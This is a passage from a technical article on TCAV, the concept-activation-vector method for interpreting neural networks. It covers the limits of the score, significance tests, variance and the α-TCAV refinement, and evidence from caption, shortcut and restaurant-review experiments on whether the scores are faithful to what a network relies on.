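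Even a full-sized step along a CAV may not add or remove the concept. In some experiments, Schrouff and colleagues reflected an activation across the boundary of the concept's linear classifier, which reversed the classifier's output. They found that an input image could produce the reflected activation while looking identical to the original, so a person would say that the concept hadn't changed. The network's prediction also stayed the same.

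### What a high score doesn't establish

A high score doesn't show that the class's inputs contain the concept, because TCAV only measures slopes at those inputs. *Cause and Effect* (2021) gives an extreme case, using an image classifier trained on pictures with captions. The training data was designed so that the caption "cat" was inconsistent with the class "dog". Yet at the network's fifth layer, the sensitivity of "dog" to that caption was positive for every sample tested, so the TCAV score would be 1. The CAV may have partly represented having any caption at all, or a step along the CAV may have raised the "dog" logit but raised the "cat" logit more.

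An analyst also can't rank concepts by their scores, because the scores ignore the size of each sensitivity. A concept with a sensitivity of 0.01 for every picture scores 1, while a concept with a sensitivity of 5 for 90% of pictures and −0.01 for the rest scores 0.9. Schrouff and colleagues found this problem with the class "basketball" in an ImageNet classifier. The ball, the jersey, the floor and the hoop all scored 1, perceived race scored 0.91 and perceived gender scored 0.85. Their own measure adds up slopes along a path from a blank image to the picture and keeps their sizes. It ranked the ball first, followed by the hoop, the floor and the jersey. The effects of race and gender were indistinguishable from those of CAVs trained on shuffled labels, though Schrouff and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove the model is unbiased.

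A high score also doesn't show that the concept causes the prediction. The coloured bars of Goyal and colleagues were one example, but there the colour was correlated with the class. Schrouff and colleagues used similar images in which colour and orientation were independent, and trained a small network that identified the orientation with 100% test accuracy. TCAV still rated colour as significant in two of the three layers. The sensitivities were smaller for colour than for orientation, but the score ignores their size because it counts only their signs. TCAV doesn't always fail in this way, since Goyal and colleagues found that it gave colour no importance when they balanced the colours.

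### The case for a fraction, and the alternatives

The score still has advantages as a summary of a class. It is easy to explain, always lies between 0 and 1, and no single picture in a class of 100 can change it by more than 0.01. It also fits Kim and colleagues' aim of describing a whole class with one number that people outside machine learning can use.

One test of TCAV used a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4. For grade 1, the concept of aneurysms had a fairly high score, although doctors associate aneurysms with a higher grade. The network also often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. A doctor consulted for the test said she would like to tell the model to give aneurysms less weight for grade 1. The score was useful because it gave her a specific suspicion about the model, but it didn't establish what was wrong. If the score is based on logits, it would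 also be high in a network where aneurysms raise the grade 1 logit a little and the grade 2 logit a lot.

Kim and colleagues acknowledged that one could use a metric that takes the size of the sensitivities into account. The "magnitude TCAV score" in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* is simply the mean sensitivity over the class. Captum, a software library for interpreting PyTorch models, offers another version next to the sign count. It adds up the positive sensitivities and divides by the sum of all the absolute values:

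$$\frac{\sum_x\max(0,S(x))}{\sum_x|S(x)|}.$$

The three summaries can disagree badly on the same five pictures:

| Sensitivities | TCAV score | Mean | Captum's magnitude score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01, 0.02, 0.01, 0.03, −5 | 0.8 | −0.99 | 0.01 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5, −0.01 | 0.8 | 4.00 | 1.00 (rounded) |
| 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 1 |
| 5, 5, 0, −5, −5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 |

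Captum's magnitude score compares the positive slopes with the negative ones. Despite its name, it doesn't measure the overall size of the effect. Multiplying every sensitivity by 1,000 leaves the score unchanged, which is why five slopes of 0.01 get the maximum. The mean keeps the overall size, but it brings back the problem of units, and large positive and negative slopes can cancel out, as in the last row. A histogram of the sensitivities would show all of these differences, but it wouldn't give a single number.

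The size has a meaningful unit if the pattern CAV keeps its original length, so that it equals the difference between the two sets' mean activations. The dot product with the gradient then estimates how much the logit would change if the activation moved by the average difference between striped and other pictures. In the earlier two-number layer, the estimate is a rise of 0.5 in the logit, both before and after rescaling the layer's numbers. But the estimate assumes that the slope at one point stays the same over that whole move, so it can be badly wrong where the logit curves.

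## Testing a score against chance and sampling noise

Any two sets of examples produce a CAV, even two sets of random photographs. A CAV from random photographs doesn't represent any concept, but it still gives every zebra picture a slope and the zebra class a TCAV score, which could easily be 0.8. To interpret a score, an analyst needs to know what scores meaningless directions produce and how much the score would change with different random examples.

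### The 2018 test

Kim and colleagues trained each CAV many times, typically 500, each time against a new batch of random examples. With $R$ runs, let $\bar T$ be the mean of the TCAV scores and $d$ their standard deviation. A two-sided t-test then measures how far the mean lies from 0.5, relative to its standard error:

$$t=\frac{\bar T-0.5}{d/\sqrt{R}}.$$

The p-value is the probability of getting a $t$ at least this far from zero, in either direction, if the true mean were 0.5. If the p-value is small enough, the concept is considered significantly related to the class.

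The test catches unstable results. In the necktie example from Aslam and colleagues, where the scores of 30 CAVs were split almost evenly between 0 and 1, $t$ is only about 0.36. Kim and colleagues found a similar case in GoogLeNet, where "dotted" got a high score for the zebra class at one middle layer. The test rejected those CAVs, and among the CAVs that passed, "striped" was always the most important concept for zebras.

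They also applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests $m$. They used $m=2$, which lowers a threshold of 0.05 to 0.025. That is lenient for how people use TCAV. Testing three concepts at nine layers takes 27 tests. If none of the concepts mattered and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at 0.025 would be about 50%.

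A small p-value also doesn't mean a large effect. If 500 scores have a mean of 0.52 and a standard deviation of 0.1, $t$ is about 4.5, which is highly significant. But in an average run, the concept doesn't raise the logit for 48% of the pictures.

### Random CAVs and the chance level

If no slope is exactly zero, CAVs trained on two random sets of the same size score 0.5 on average. Either set could have carried the concept label, and swapping the labels reverses the CAV, so the two scores add up to 1.

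Zero slopes lower the chance level. If the gradient is zero for 70 of 100 zebra pictures, random CAVs score 0.15 on average. A concept with a score of 0.3 is well above chance, but a test against 0.5 would show a significant negative influence. The chance level can also shift if the two sets used to train a CAV differ in size, because swapping their labels no longer gives an equally likely outcome.

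A safer approach is to measure the chance level with random CAVs, which are trained on two sets of random examples. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) trained 30 CAVs per concept, using the same concept set but a different random set each time. They made random CAVs by pairing up the random sets, then compared the scores of the concept CAVs and random CAVs with Welch's t-test, which tests whether two means are equal without assuming equal variances. They required a p-value below 0.01 to reduce false discoveries. They call the mean score of the random CAVs the null and report that it is often very close to 0.5.

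A small drawback of pairing is that the scores are not independent. Ten random sets give 45 pairs, and each set appears in nine of them. A t-test that treats the 45 scores as independent will overstate how precisely the analyst knows the chance level.

Nicolson and colleagues also avoided layers where a CAV's TCAV score can only be 0 or 1. For most of their analysis, they used only CAVs whose classifiers reached at least 90% accuracy on held-out examples.

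### What the p-value leaves out

In both versions of the test, only the comparison examples change between runs, while the concept set and the zebra pictures stay the same. A small p-value therefore shows that the average score would still differ from chance with new comparison sets, but not that the result would hold for 50 other striped photographs or other zebra pictures.

A meaningless concept set can pass a test against chance. Suppose an analyst calls 50 random photographs a concept and keeps them fixed, while drawing 50 new comparison photographs for each of 500 runs. The fixed set's mean activation will differ slightly, by chance, from the average over all random photographs. This difference is the same in every run, so the CAVs tend to point in a similar direction.

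The effect is easy to calculate for difference-of-means CAVs at a layer followed only by linear steps, where each run scores 0 or 1. If the set means are roughly normal, the fixed set's chance deviation is typically as large as the noise from each new comparison set, so the long-run share of runs that score 1 is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. With 500 runs and a threshold of 0.025, the test against 0.5 rejects whenever that share is below about 0.45 or above about 0.55, so the fake concept passes about 90% of the time. With 30 concept CAVs, 30 independent random CAVs and a threshold of 0.01, it passes nearly 40% of the time, and more runs would raise that rate. The problem should be milder at layers where the slopes vary between pictures, but it doesn't disappear.

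One remedy is to treat random image sets as fake concepts. The analyst holds each fake concept fixed, redraws the comparison sets, and records the average score. If a real concept's average is further from the chance level than the averages of all 99 fake concepts, the result is unlikely to be due to which images happened to be in the concept set. This takes about 100 times as many CAVs, which is practical with difference-of-means CAVs but slow with SVMs.

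The sampling error from the class inputs is easier to estimate. For a fixed CAV, a score of 0.7 from 50 randomly chosen zebra pictures has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.7\times0.3/50}$, or about 0.065.

### How quickly a CAV settles down

Wenkmann and Garreau studied how much a CAV varies as the number of comparison examples, $N$, grows while the concept set stays fixed. This matches common practice, since labelled concept examples are scarce and random ones are cheap. Their main theorem covers CAVs from logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, and has four assumptions:

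1. The comparison activations surround the mean of the concept activations, so that a fixed share of them lies beyond it in every direction.
2. The classifier's intercept falls at the right rate as comparison examples pile up. The baseline odds of "concept" must shrink in proportion to $1/N$.
3. The weights converge to some fixed vector $w_\infty$.
4. Very large activations are rare enough. Bounded activations meet this condition, and so do Gaussian ones.

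Write $w_N$ for the weights from $N$ comparison examples. The theorem is that

$$\sqrt{N}\,(w_N-w_\infty)\;\to\;\mathcal N(0,\Sigma),$$

where the arrow means that the distribution on the left approaches a normal distribution with mean zero and some fixed covariance matrix $\Sigma$. For large $N$, the CAV therefore behaves like its limit plus Gaussian noise with covariance $\Sigma/N$. Under a further technical condition, the variance itself falls as $1/N$. Ten times as many comparison examples cut the variance by a factor of ten and the typical error by about three.

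The third assumption already contains much of the result, because it takes for granted that the CAV converges. The theorem adds the speed of convergence and the shape of the noise. The difference of means doesn't require this assumption. If $\Sigma_r$ is the covariance of the comparison activations, the variances of the CAV's entries add up to exactly $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_r)/N$, where the trace $\operatorname{tr}$ is the sum of the diagonal entries.

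An input's sensitivity is the dot product of the CAV with a fixed gradient $g$, so it also becomes approximately normal, with variance $g^\top\Sigma g/N$.

Wenkmann and Garreau tested the $1/N$ law on four types of data:

- For images, they used the concepts "striped", "zigzagged" and "dotted" with ResNet-50 and several other ImageNet classifiers.
- For tables, they trained a small network to predict from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000, and used "male" and "female" as concepts.
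- For text, they used film reviews with a BERT-based sentiment classifier and the small language model SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct. The concepts were sets of positive, negative and neutral adjectives.
- For images combined with text, they used the vision-language models CLIP and LLaVA-1.5. With CLIP, the output was the similarity between a zebra picture and the phrase "a photo of a zebra", in place of a logit.

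They varied $N$ from 10 to 300, trained 50 CAVs at each value, and repeated everything ten times. They conclude that the variance falls roughly as $1/N$ for every data type and estimator. But their fitted curves, which have the form $a/N+b$, show large differences between estimators. At one ResNet-50 layer, the curves imply these changes:

| Estimator | Variance at N = 10 | Variance at N = 300 | Factor by which it fell |
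|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.735 | 0.035 | 21 |
| Logistic regression | 0.871 | 0.126 | 7 |
| SVM | 0.789 | 0.498 | 1.6 |

If variance were exactly proportional to $1/N$, it would fall by a factor of 30. The variance of the difference of means falls by nearly that much, whereas the SVM's hardly falls. The random order in which the training software processes the examples might be one cause. The SVM's variance matters in practice because the original TCAV code uses this kind of SVM by default.

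Other choices mattered less. In tests on the census data, the layer, the rescaling of activations and the strength of the penalty changed the size of the variance but not the general trend. The random starting point for fitting the CAV made almost no difference.

More comparison examples can't remove the noise from the concept set. Schnoor and colleagues treat both sets as random samples, and give the covariance of a difference-of-means CAV with $m$ concept examples and $N$ comparison examples as

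$$\operatorname{Cov}(v)=\frac{\Sigma_c}{m}+\frac{\Sigma_r}{N},$$

where $\Sigma_c$ is the covariance of the concept activations. Suppose both sets have the same scatter and start with 50 examples each. Raising $N$ from 50 to 5,000 then cuts the variance only by about half, because the first term doesn't change. Wenkmann and Garreau found a similar pattern when they varied the size of the concept set instead. More concept examples generally made the CAVs and the sensitivities more stable.

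### Why the score can stay noisy

Wenkmann and Garreau found that the variance of the TCAV score often falls at first and then levels off, even as the CAV keeps getting more stable. They attribute this to inputs whose sensitivity is at or near zero. TCAV counts only the sign of each input's sensitivity, and a tiny change in the CAV is enough to flip the sign for these inputs.

To see how this works, let $\mu$ be the sensitivity that an input would have with unlimited comparison examples, and let the noise around it be normal with variance $\sigma^2/N$. The sensitivity is then positive in a fraction

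$$p=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt N\,\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

of runs, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. The input contributes a 0 or a 1 to the count, with variance $p(1-p)$. If $\mu=0.1\sigma$, the sign is positive in 62% of runs with $N=10$, 84% with $N=100$ and 99.9% with $N=1{,}000$. If $\mu=0$, it is positive in 50% of runs however large $N$ is, and the variance stays at its maximum of 0.25.

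Adding comparison examples eventually removes the noise from an input unless $\mu$ is exactly zero while the gradient isn't, which should be rare. But an input with $\mu=0.01\sigma$ would need about 54,000 comparison examples before 99% of runs agreed on its sign. In an experiment that stops at 300, its contribution to the noise looks constant.

Adding more zebra pictures doesn't necessarily average out the noise, because all the slopes in a run depend on the same CAV. The slopes for borderline pictures with similar gradients therefore change sign together.

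The remaining noise varies a lot. With logistic regression on ResNet-50, the fitted curve for the score levels off at a variance of 0.00134 (a standard deviation of about 0.04), which is harmless for most purposes. At one layer of the BERT-based sentiment classifier, the curve levels off at a standard deviation of 0.15, enough to turn a score of 0.65 into 0.5.

### Averaging over runs

Kim's code averages the scores from several runs, and Wenkmann and Garreau recommend keeping this practice. The analyst divides $R$ random examples into $s$ separate batches, trains a CAV on each batch, and averages the $s$ scores. If the scores are independent and have equal variance, averaging them divides the variance by $s$. In an experiment with 2,000 random images, the variance of the average fell as the number of batches rose.

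They recommend using the difference of means and as many comparison examples as possible in one run to get a stable direction, for example to steer a model or remove a bias. For a stable TCAV score, they recommend spreading the examples over several runs of modest size. Doubling the number of runs raised the computing time by a factor of about 1.5 in their experiments. They don't give a universal number of examples, because the right number depends on the network, the layer and the software.

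Schnoor and colleagues point out that, with a fixed supply of examples, more runs mean fewer examples per run, which makes each CAV noisier and pulls the average score towards 0.5. In the model above, an input with $\mu=0.1\sigma$ counts as positive 99.9% of the time with one CAV from 1,000 examples. With ten CAVs from 100 examples each, it counts as positive for only 84% of them on average.

### α-TCAV

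Schnoor and colleagues propose to train one CAV on all the examples and to replace the yes-or-no count with a smooth one. Their method, α-TCAV, gives an input $x$ the value

$$\Phi\!\left(\kappa\,\frac{S(x)}{\tau(x)}\right)$$

and averages these values over the class. Here $S(x)$ is the sensitivity, $\tau(x)$ is its standard deviation due to noise in the CAV, and $\kappa$ is a positive number that sets how sharply the value rises from 0 to 1. A very large $\kappa$ brings back the ordinary TCAV score, and a $\kappa$ near zero gives every input about one half. The α in the name is the ratio $\kappa/\tau$.

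The noise level $\tau$ follows from the covariance of the CAV, since $\tau^2=g^\top\operatorname{Cov}(v)\,g$. For a difference-of-means CAV this is easy to compute without retraining. The analyst takes the dot product of every concept and comparison activation with the input's gradient $g$. If these products have variance $V_c$ in the concept set and $V_r$ in the comparison set, then

$$\tau^2=\frac{V_c}{m}+\frac{V_r}{N}.$$

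The sensitivity $S$ is the difference between the two sets' average products, so $S/\tau$ is Welch's t-statistic for those products. Unlike the earlier significance tests, it includes the noise from the concept set. If the gradient is zero, $S$ and $\tau$ are both zero and $S/\tau$ is undefined, so the analyst assigns one half by convention.

Schnoor and colleagues derive two values for $\kappa$. The first treats the true sensitivity $\mu$ as unknown. Given $\mu$, the estimate $S$ is normal with mean $\mu$ and variance $\tau^2$. If every value of $\mu$ is equally plausible beforehand (a flat prior), Bayes' rule makes $\mu$ normal with mean $S$ and variance $\tau^2$ once $S$ is known. Hence

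$$P(\mu>0\mid S)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{S}{\tau}\right),$$

which is the formula with $\kappa=1$. The value for each input is the probability that the concept's true influence on it is positive.

The second value reproduces the average of $s$ runs. Suppose the analyst splits both sets into $s$ equal batches. A sensitivity from one batch has variance $s\tau^2$, and the pooled sensitivity $S$ is the average of the $s$ batch sensitivities. Once $S$ is known, each batch sensitivity is normal with mean $S$ and variance $s\tau^2-\tau^2=(s-1)\tau^2$. The probability that it is positive is therefore

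$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{S}{\sqrt{s-1}\;\tau}\right),$$

so $\kappa=1/\sqrt{s-1}$. This is what the $s$-run average would be, on average, over all the ways in which the batches could have turned out given the pooled CAV. It has the same mean as the $s$-run average but leaves out the luck of the split, so its variance can't be larger. For an input with $\mu=0$, the variance is about a third lower.

For example, an input whose sensitivity is one standard deviation above zero has $S/\tau=1$. Ordinary TCAV counts it as 1, while setting $\kappa=1$ gives it $\Phi(1)\approx0.84$. Matching ten runs requires $\kappa=1/\sqrt9=1/3$, which gives the input $\Phi(1/3)\approx0.63$. This value is lower because CAVs from a tenth of the data are noisier.

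A high α-TCAV score doesn't imply a large effect, because with enough examples even a tiny sensitivity is many standard deviations from zero. The score then approaches the ordinary TCAV score. The probability for $\kappa=1$ also concerns the direction that the two sets would give with unlimited examples, which may not represent the concept well.

### Results on bird photographs

Schnoor and colleagues tested the method on CUB, a collection of bird photographs with labelled attributes. They trained a nonlinear classifier on fixed representations from an image network. They examined ten attributes and ten bird classes, with 40, 160 or 400 examples per CAV. In each setting they redrew the examples 250 times and compared ordinary TCAV, the average of five runs, and α-TCAV with both values of $\kappa$. To judge the results, they estimated a reference CAV from separate data and checked whether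 each method predicted the sign of the reference sensitivity.

Ordinary TCAV varied most between redraws. The version of α-TCAV that matches five runs ($\kappa=1/2$) varied least, and its error for the class score was close to that of the five-run average. The version with $\kappa=1$ gave the most accurate probabilities for individual inputs. However, the accuracy test left out inputs whose reference sensitivity was too close to zero to determine its sign, which are the borderline cases that motivated the method.

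The variance of the class score fell with more examples for every method, including ordinary TCAV, so it need not level off permanently. The fall was generally slower than $1/N$. Smoothing hardly changed the ranking of concepts. The ranking with $\kappa=1$ nearly matched that of ordinary TCAV, and the ranking with $\kappa=1/2$ nearly matched that of the five-run average.

The choice of reference made a larger difference. The first reference CAV pooled all birds with an attribute and all birds without it. Since some species have the attribute more often, this direction may partly represent species. The second reference compared birds with and without the attribute within each species and averaged the results. The two references could give very different TCAV scores for the same attribute and class. With the second reference, $\kappa=1/2$ was generally more reliable, probably because it gives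 more conservative values. More data didn't fix the mismatch, and the error of some smoothed methods rose slightly as the CAV became more precise.

### Splitting or pooling the examples

The two papers give opposite advice on what to do with a fixed number of random examples. Wenkmann and Garreau want a TCAV score that changes little from one analysis to the next, and they keep the sign count. Schnoor and colleagues want the most accurate score from the same data, and they drop the sign count. The normal model above shows how the options compare for two inputs and 1,000 examples:

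| Method | Weak influence (μ = 0.01σ): mean, standard deviation | Stronger influence (μ = 0.1σ): mean, standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Sign count, one CAV | 0.62, 0.48 | 0.999, 0.03 |
| Sign count, average of ten CAVs | 0.54, 0.16 | 0.84, 0.12 |
| α-TCAV, κ = 1/3 | 0.54, 0.13 | 0.84, 0.08 |
| α-TCAV, κ = 1 | 0.59, 0.28 | 0.99, 0.04 |

With the sign count, splitting makes the score much more stable for the weak influence but less stable for the stronger one, where it also moves the mean away from the correct value of 1. Wenkmann and Garreau's advice is therefore right when many inputs are borderline, but one large run is better when few are. Their calculation treats the variance of a single run as constant, which is reasonable only when many inputs are borderline.

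Pooling with $\kappa=1/3$ beats the ten-run average for both inputs, and Schnoor and colleagues prove that this advantage also holds for class scores. Their proof assumes difference-of-means CAVs, Gaussian activations, a known covariance and a concept set that is split along with the comparison set. Analysts usually reuse the whole concept set in every run, since splitting 50 striped photographs into ten batches would leave five in each. The argument still works in that case if $\tau$ includes only the noise from the comparison set.

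For difference-of-means CAVs, pooling with $\kappa=1$ seems the better default because it uses all the data and its values have a clear meaning. The conflict also matters less when random images are plentiful, since the analyst can then have both many runs and large comparison sets. SVMs have no comparably simple formula for $\tau$. The analyst would have to estimate it by retraining the CAV on resampled examples, so averaging over runs remains simpler.

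## Whether the score matches what a network relies on

A TCAV score can pass every statistical test and still misrepresent what the network relies on. An explanation is faithful if it describes what the model uses. If a classifier recognises zebras by the dry grass behind them, a faithful explanation would give grass much more weight than stripes, even though most people would find stripes more convincing.

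*Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) measures faithfulness by using a rule to turn the explanation into a prediction of the model's output, then calculating the distance between that prediction and the real output. A TCAV score contains too little information to predict an output, so it needs a weaker test. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) use one that checks only whether an explanation ranks one concept above another exactly when the first has the larger causal effect on the model.

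Either test needs a correct answer to compare with, and nobody has one for an ordinary trained network, so researchers construct one. Some plant a feature in the training data, then alter inputs to check whether the network learned to use it. The FunnyBirds images, where a single part identifies each class, are an example of this. Others take a trained network, change one concept in the input and measure how the output changes.

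### The caption experiment

In 2018, Kim and colleagues tested TCAV on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture. The noise level $p$ was the chance that a random word, such as "rabbit", replaced the right caption. At $p=0$, every picture of a cab had the word "cab" at the bottom. The team trained four networks, each at a different noise level. A network could learn to recognise the object, read the caption, or do both.

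To find out whether each network had learned to use the object or the caption, the researchers measured its accuracy on pictures without captions. They concluded that the network had used the object if accuracy stayed high and had depended on the caption if it dropped, and they treated this result as approximate ground truth. For TCAV, they made an image CAV from each class's pictures and a caption CAV from pictures in which they had randomly shuffled every pixel outside the caption.

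For cabs, all four networks relied more on the image than on the caption, and the TCAV score for the image concept was high for all of them. For cucumbers, whether a network relied more on the image or the caption depended on how noisy the captions were. As the captions became less reliable, accuracy without captions rose, and so did the TCAV score for the image concept.

The cucumber result is more informative than the cab result, because a method that always favoured the image would have passed the cab test. For cucumbers, the right answer differed between networks, and the score changed with it. Still, this is only a matching trend across four networks for one class.

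The ground truth is also approximate. High accuracy without captions shows that the network can classify images from the object alone, but not that a caption has no effect when there is one. A network that uses both might still classify a cab as a cucumber if the caption is "cucumber". Swapping the captions would have tested this. TCAV did worse in the later caption experiment in *Cause and Effect*, where the caption "cat" appeared to support the class "dog".

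### What people could tell from heatmaps

Kim and colleagues also tested whether people could get the right answer from saliency maps of the same networks. They recruited 50 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and used the networks with 0% and 100% noise. Each person saw maps from one network and did six tasks, one for each combination of three classes and two saliency methods. In each task, the person looked at four pictures with their maps, rated the importance of the image and of the caption on 10-point scales, and rated their confidence.

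The saliency maps conveyed which concept was more important 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In more than half of the conditions, people either saw no significant difference between image and caption or picked the wrong one. For cabs in the network with 0% noise, people thought the caption mattered more. They were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. Whenever one saliency method conveyed the right answer, the other failed to.

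The study is good evidence against those heatmaps, but it doesn't show that people would have done better with TCAV, because the participants never saw any TCAV results.

### Planted shortcuts

A later study, which Kim co-authored, did give people TCAV. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They planted one of three signals in the pictures of a single class: a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. To check that a network had learned the shortcut to class $j$, they added the signal to pictures that the network had put in other classes, and measured

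$$P\bigl(\text{prediction with the signal}=j\;\big|\;\text{prediction without it}\neq j\bigr).$$

Networks above 0.85 counted as relying on the signal. Networks below 0.1 for every signal and class counted as normal. This is a better ground truth than accuracy without captions, because it measures what happens when the signal appears. It also provides networks for which the correct result is that the signal doesn't matter.

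When the analyst knew the signal and tested it as a concept, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but was less effective for the blur. Adebayo and colleagues then simulated an analyst who doesn't know about the signal and has only ordinary pictures. They compared the explanations of shortcut-using networks with those of normal networks on such pictures, and none of the methods they tried reliably distinguished the two. This is unsurprising for TCAV, since the analyst has to supply the concept.

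In the user study, 200 people judged whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment. About half had trained a machine learning model before. Some saw TCAV results, and others saw a saliency method, a list of influential training pictures, or only the model's predictions. The researchers told only one group about possible shortcuts. None of the methods helped the uninformed group. In the informed group, only TCAV helped, and only for visible shortcuts. This is some evidence that people can use TCAV to confirm a specific suspicion they already have about a network.

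### Evidence from ordinary networks

Most of the 2018 evidence came from networks whose reliance on the tested concepts was not already known. One check on the CAVs was to sort pictures by their similarity to a CAV, as in the "CEO" example. Another was to start from a random image and adjust it until its activation pointed strongly along the CAV. The resulting patterns for "knitted texture", "corgi" and "Siberian husky" were recognisable.

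These checks can catch a bad CAV, but a CAV that produces a convincing picture may also respond to something else. *Probing the Probes* (2025) deliberately trained CAVs to detect features that accompany a concept but aren't necessary for it, and compared them with CAVs from ordinary classifiers. The ordinary CAVs often separated the examples accurately while relying heavily on such features. Altered example sets can also distort this kind of explanation.

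Kim and colleagues then computed scores for GoogLeNet and Inception-v3. Many results matched common sense:

- "Siberian husky" mattered for dogsleds, much as "red" did for fire engines and "striped" for zebras.
- "Female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", although gender was not among the labels that the networks had learned to predict.
- For ping-pong balls, the scores confirmed an earlier finding that the class was linked to one race. The race concept had a stronger effect in layers closer to the output, whereas textures already had an influence in earlier layers.
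- "Arms" mattered more for dumbbells than the other concepts they tried, with only 30 pictures per concept.

Agreement with common sense is weak evidence that a score is faithful to the network, because a score that only reflected which things appear together in photographs would often agree with common sense too. The dumbbell result is somewhat stronger evidence, because an independent method had already suggested that the network mixed up dumbbells and arms. Other researchers had generated an image to activate the network's dumbbell unit, and it showed a dumbbell with an arm attached.

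Kim and colleagues could check the scores differently for the network that grades diabetic retinopathy, because doctors know which signs go with which grade. For grade 4, the most severe, the scores were high for signs that doctors associate with it and low for an irrelevant one. Microaneurysms, which belong to grade 1, scored high for that grade. Aneurysms also scored unexpectedly high for grade 1, which Kim and colleagues linked to the network's tendency to mistake that grade for grade 2.

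Raising the grade 1 logit would on its own make the error rarer, which weakens that link. An analyst could compute the sensitivity of grade 2 on the same pictures to check whether aneurysms raise the grade 2 logit more than the grade 1 logit.

A small experiment with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a network, is also suggestive. Kim and colleagues altered a noise image and a photograph of something other than a zebra until the network classified both as zebras with at least 99% confidence. The TCAV scores for these images were distributed differently from the scores for real zebras. The network may have reached the label in a different way, but slopes at such unusual activations could differ for many reasons.

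### A test on restaurant reviews

The least favourable comparison for TCAV comes from language. In *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) paid crowdworkers to rewrite each of 2,299 restaurant reviews from OpenTable, changing one aspect at a time and keeping everything else the same. The aspects were food, service, ambiance and noise, and each could be positive, negative or absent from the text. "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" might become "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter". The originals and rewrites total 15,089 texts. Five people labelled each text, and for 99% of the edits the majority agreed that the aspect had changed as intended.

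They then trained language models to predict a review's star rating and ran them on both versions of each review. The difference between the two outputs measures the effect of the change. For the language model BERT, changing the description of the food from bad to good raised the predicted rating by 1.90 stars on average, and the same change for noise raised it by 0.75. Human raters gave almost the same differences, 1.84 and 0.72.

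Each explanation method had to estimate the change in the model's class probabilities from the original review. Abraham and colleagues scored the estimates in three ways. The direction error is 0 if the estimate points the same way as the true change and 1 if the two are at right angles. The size error compares only the lengths, and the combined error is the ordinary distance between estimate and truth. These are the results for BERT with five star ratings, where lower is better:

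| Method | How it estimates the effect | Direction | Size | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | Subtracts two random sets of probabilities | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| Approximate counterfactual | Uses the model's output for another real review with the desired aspects | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| S-Learner | Fits a simple model that predicts the output from the four aspects | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
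| CONEXP | Compares average outputs for reviews with the old and new value | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| INLP | Removes directions that reveal the aspect from the activation | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| CausaLM | Trains a second model that lacks the concept | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| TCAV, adapted | Uses the slopes along a CAV | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| ConceptSHAP | Divides credit among CAVs | 1.11 | 0.56 | 1.25 |

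TCAV's direction error was no better than guessing, staying between 0.99 and 1.02 for all four models tested and for two, three or five rating classes. Most methods failed to beat the approximate counterfactual, which was meant as a simple baseline.

This version of TCAV was quite different from the original, however. Abraham and colleagues needed an estimate for each review, so they used the raw sensitivities instead of counting signs. They passed these through the tanh function, which maps any number to between −1 and 1 but doesn't turn the slope of a logit into a change in probability.

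The size errors probably reflect this mismatch. If a method always predicted no change, its size error and combined error would both equal the length of the true change. TCAV's two errors were close to each other, at 0.78 and 0.82 with five classes and 0.55 and 0.56 with three, so its slopes were probably tiny compared with the measured effects. This could also explain why TCAV's size error was much better than a random guess with two classes (0.30 against 0.52) but worse with five, which puzzled Abraham and colleagues. If most edits hardly change a two-class prediction, an estimate near zero will often be about right.

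The choice of CAV was a bigger handicap. The "food" CAV pointed from reviews that don't mention food to reviews that do, whether they praise it or complain about it. The estimate was the same whether the edited review described the food as terrible or no longer mentioned it. In a favourable review, a step towards "mentions food" might raise the rating, while either of those edits would lower it. A fairer test would use a CAV that points from bad food to good food and reverse its sign when the edit goes the other way.

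The handicap doesn't fully explain the result, because INLP also lacked information about the edit's target and still had the lowest direction error on BERT. INLP trains linear classifiers to find directions that reveal the aspect, removes those directions from the activation, and feeds what is left to the rest of the model. Removing good food should lower the rating and removing bad food should raise it, so the original review already provides much of the information about which way the rating should move. Linear directions can evidently be useful here, at least when the method makes a full-sized change to the activation. But INLP's advantage disappeared on the language model GPT-2, where its direction error was also 1.00.

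CEBaB is therefore strong evidence against using slopes along an "aspect mentioned" CAV to predict the effect of an edit. It is much weaker evidence about the TCAV score, which summarises the signs of the slopes over a class and makes no prediction about a single review.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Toker and colleagues object to CEBaB's ground truth because, in their view, comparing explanations with human rewrites partly measures how well a method imitates human editing. They instead write down a causal model that generates the texts. In one of their three datasets, for example, a nurse's gender affects which department the nurse works in, and both affect the risk of violence at work. To change a concept, they hold all the random influences fixed, set the new value, recompute every concept that depends on it, and have GPT-4o write the text again with the same template and persona. In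 one of their interviews, changing the nurse from male to female also moves the nurse from psychiatry to intensive care.

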